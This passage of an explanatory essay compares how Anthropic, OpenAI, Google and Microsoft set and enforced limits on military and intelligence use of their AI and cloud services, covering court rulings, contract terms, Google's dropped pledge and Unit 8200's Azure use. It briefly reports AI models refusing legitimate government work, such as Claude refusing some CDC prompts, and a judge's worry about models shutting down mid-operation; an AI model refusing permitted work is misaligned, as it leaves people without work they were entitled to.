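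The majority also accepted the department's argument about reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Models sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

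Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her position is stronger on the consequences, because if the department can label a company a security risk over openly stated terms, any supplier that replaces Anthropic has a reason to accept whatever the department asks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case.

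Anthropic filed that request on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to appeal against Lin's ruling.

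The department hasn't waited for the courts to finish. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But Lin cited news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability.

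Neither court had to decide whether the military should be able to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most points, wrote that the department could choose any supplier it liked. The department therefore had a sound case for switching suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do, but a much weaker one for trying to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

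The dispute also shows a limit of reviewing a use before the sale. Anthropic settled its conditions before signing the 2025 agreement, and the department accepted them. Once the military relied on Claude, it reopened the terms from a much stronger position.

### OpenAI's terms with the same department

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI named three uses it wouldn't support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are close to the bans Anthropic had refused to give up, so the difference is mostly who interprets and enforces them.

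| | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permission | Many national security uses, with two bans | All lawful purposes, subject to safety and oversight protocols |
| Where the model runs | Systems run by the department or its contractors | Cloud only, not on devices such as drones |
| Safeguards in operation | Limited monitoring that Anthropic can't see | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |
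| Company staff | No role in the department's use | OpenAI staff "in the loop" |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that these safeguards, together with the contract and existing law, make the forbidden uses impossible. OpenAI considers its approach safer than relying mainly on a usage policy, and it has a point, because a company that runs its own filters has some chance of noticing a breach, while Anthropic had to trust the department. OpenAI also says it told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply-chain risk.

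But the contract wording that OpenAI published begins by permitting all lawful purposes. Suppose the department lawfully buys location records for 50 million Americans and wants a model to find everyone who attended a protest. The department's lawyers could approve this if "lawful" sets the limit, but the company's filters should block it if OpenAI's ban on mass surveillance does. Anthropic objected to this kind of gap between what the law allows and what AI makes possible.

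Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that observers suspected OpenAI's protections were weaker, or even worthless, because Hegseth had just refused to concede these points to Anthropic. After widespread criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter wording. The Intercept (2026) quotes him as saying the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use OpenAI's services. The Intercept thought the company's changing explanations raised more questions than they answered.

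OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the reason the appeals court accepted for excluding Anthropic, which was the department's fear that a supplier's restrictions might interrupt an operation. Anthropic couldn't interfere with a deployed model, but OpenAI can update its filters while the military is using the system. If the published description is accurate, the department let OpenAI have more practical control than Anthropic ever had. It may have cared less about technical control than about having a contract that recognised its authority.

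### Google drops its pledge

Google's 2018 principles came out of protests by thousands of its employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract on the project lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's pledge was narrower than its reputation suggested. It allowed some military work, and in 2022 the company became one of four sharing a large Pentagon contract for cloud computing. The pledge's rule was about purpose, so it barely applied to general-purpose services, which have no single main purpose.

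In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications. Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, defended the change by saying that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. Five months later Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. The list might not have blocked the agreement, which also covered work such as logistics.

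A public pledge takes less work than any other kind of review before a sale, because sales staff know not to pursue a forbidden project and no committee has to meet. But Google could withdraw its pledge without asking the employees who had demanded it or the people it was meant to protect. Anthropic's bans lasted longer under pressure partly because they were in a contract, which the department couldn't rewrite on its own.

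The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so governments and their suppliers largely decide on these uses themselves.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate.

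On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the investigation had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but continued its other work for Israel's defence ministry, such as cybersecurity.

A few months earlier, Microsoft had announced that a first review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged then that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own systems. In the second investigation, it again avoided reading the customer's data, out of respect for privacy, and relied on its own business records. Reporters had sources inside the unit and the company, so they learned about the use before Microsoft's senior management was willing to confirm it.

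A review before the sale might well have missed this. Storage is one of the most ordinary cloud services, and an army can have many harmless reasons to buy it. A customer can also rent it without the help from Microsoft's staff that would trigger a sensitive-use review. The Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with the unit on security, but an engineer can protect files without knowing that they contain a population's phone calls.

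Microsoft could have learned more by asking better questions as the account grew. An intelligence unit that suddenly needs to store millions of hours of audio is unusual, and a supplier can see the volume without listening to the recordings. For customers like this, Microsoft could require a new review before any large expansion and reserve a contractual right to have an independent, security-cleared auditor inspect the use. A government might refuse those terms, but Microsoft would then learn of the disagreement before the customer depended on its service.
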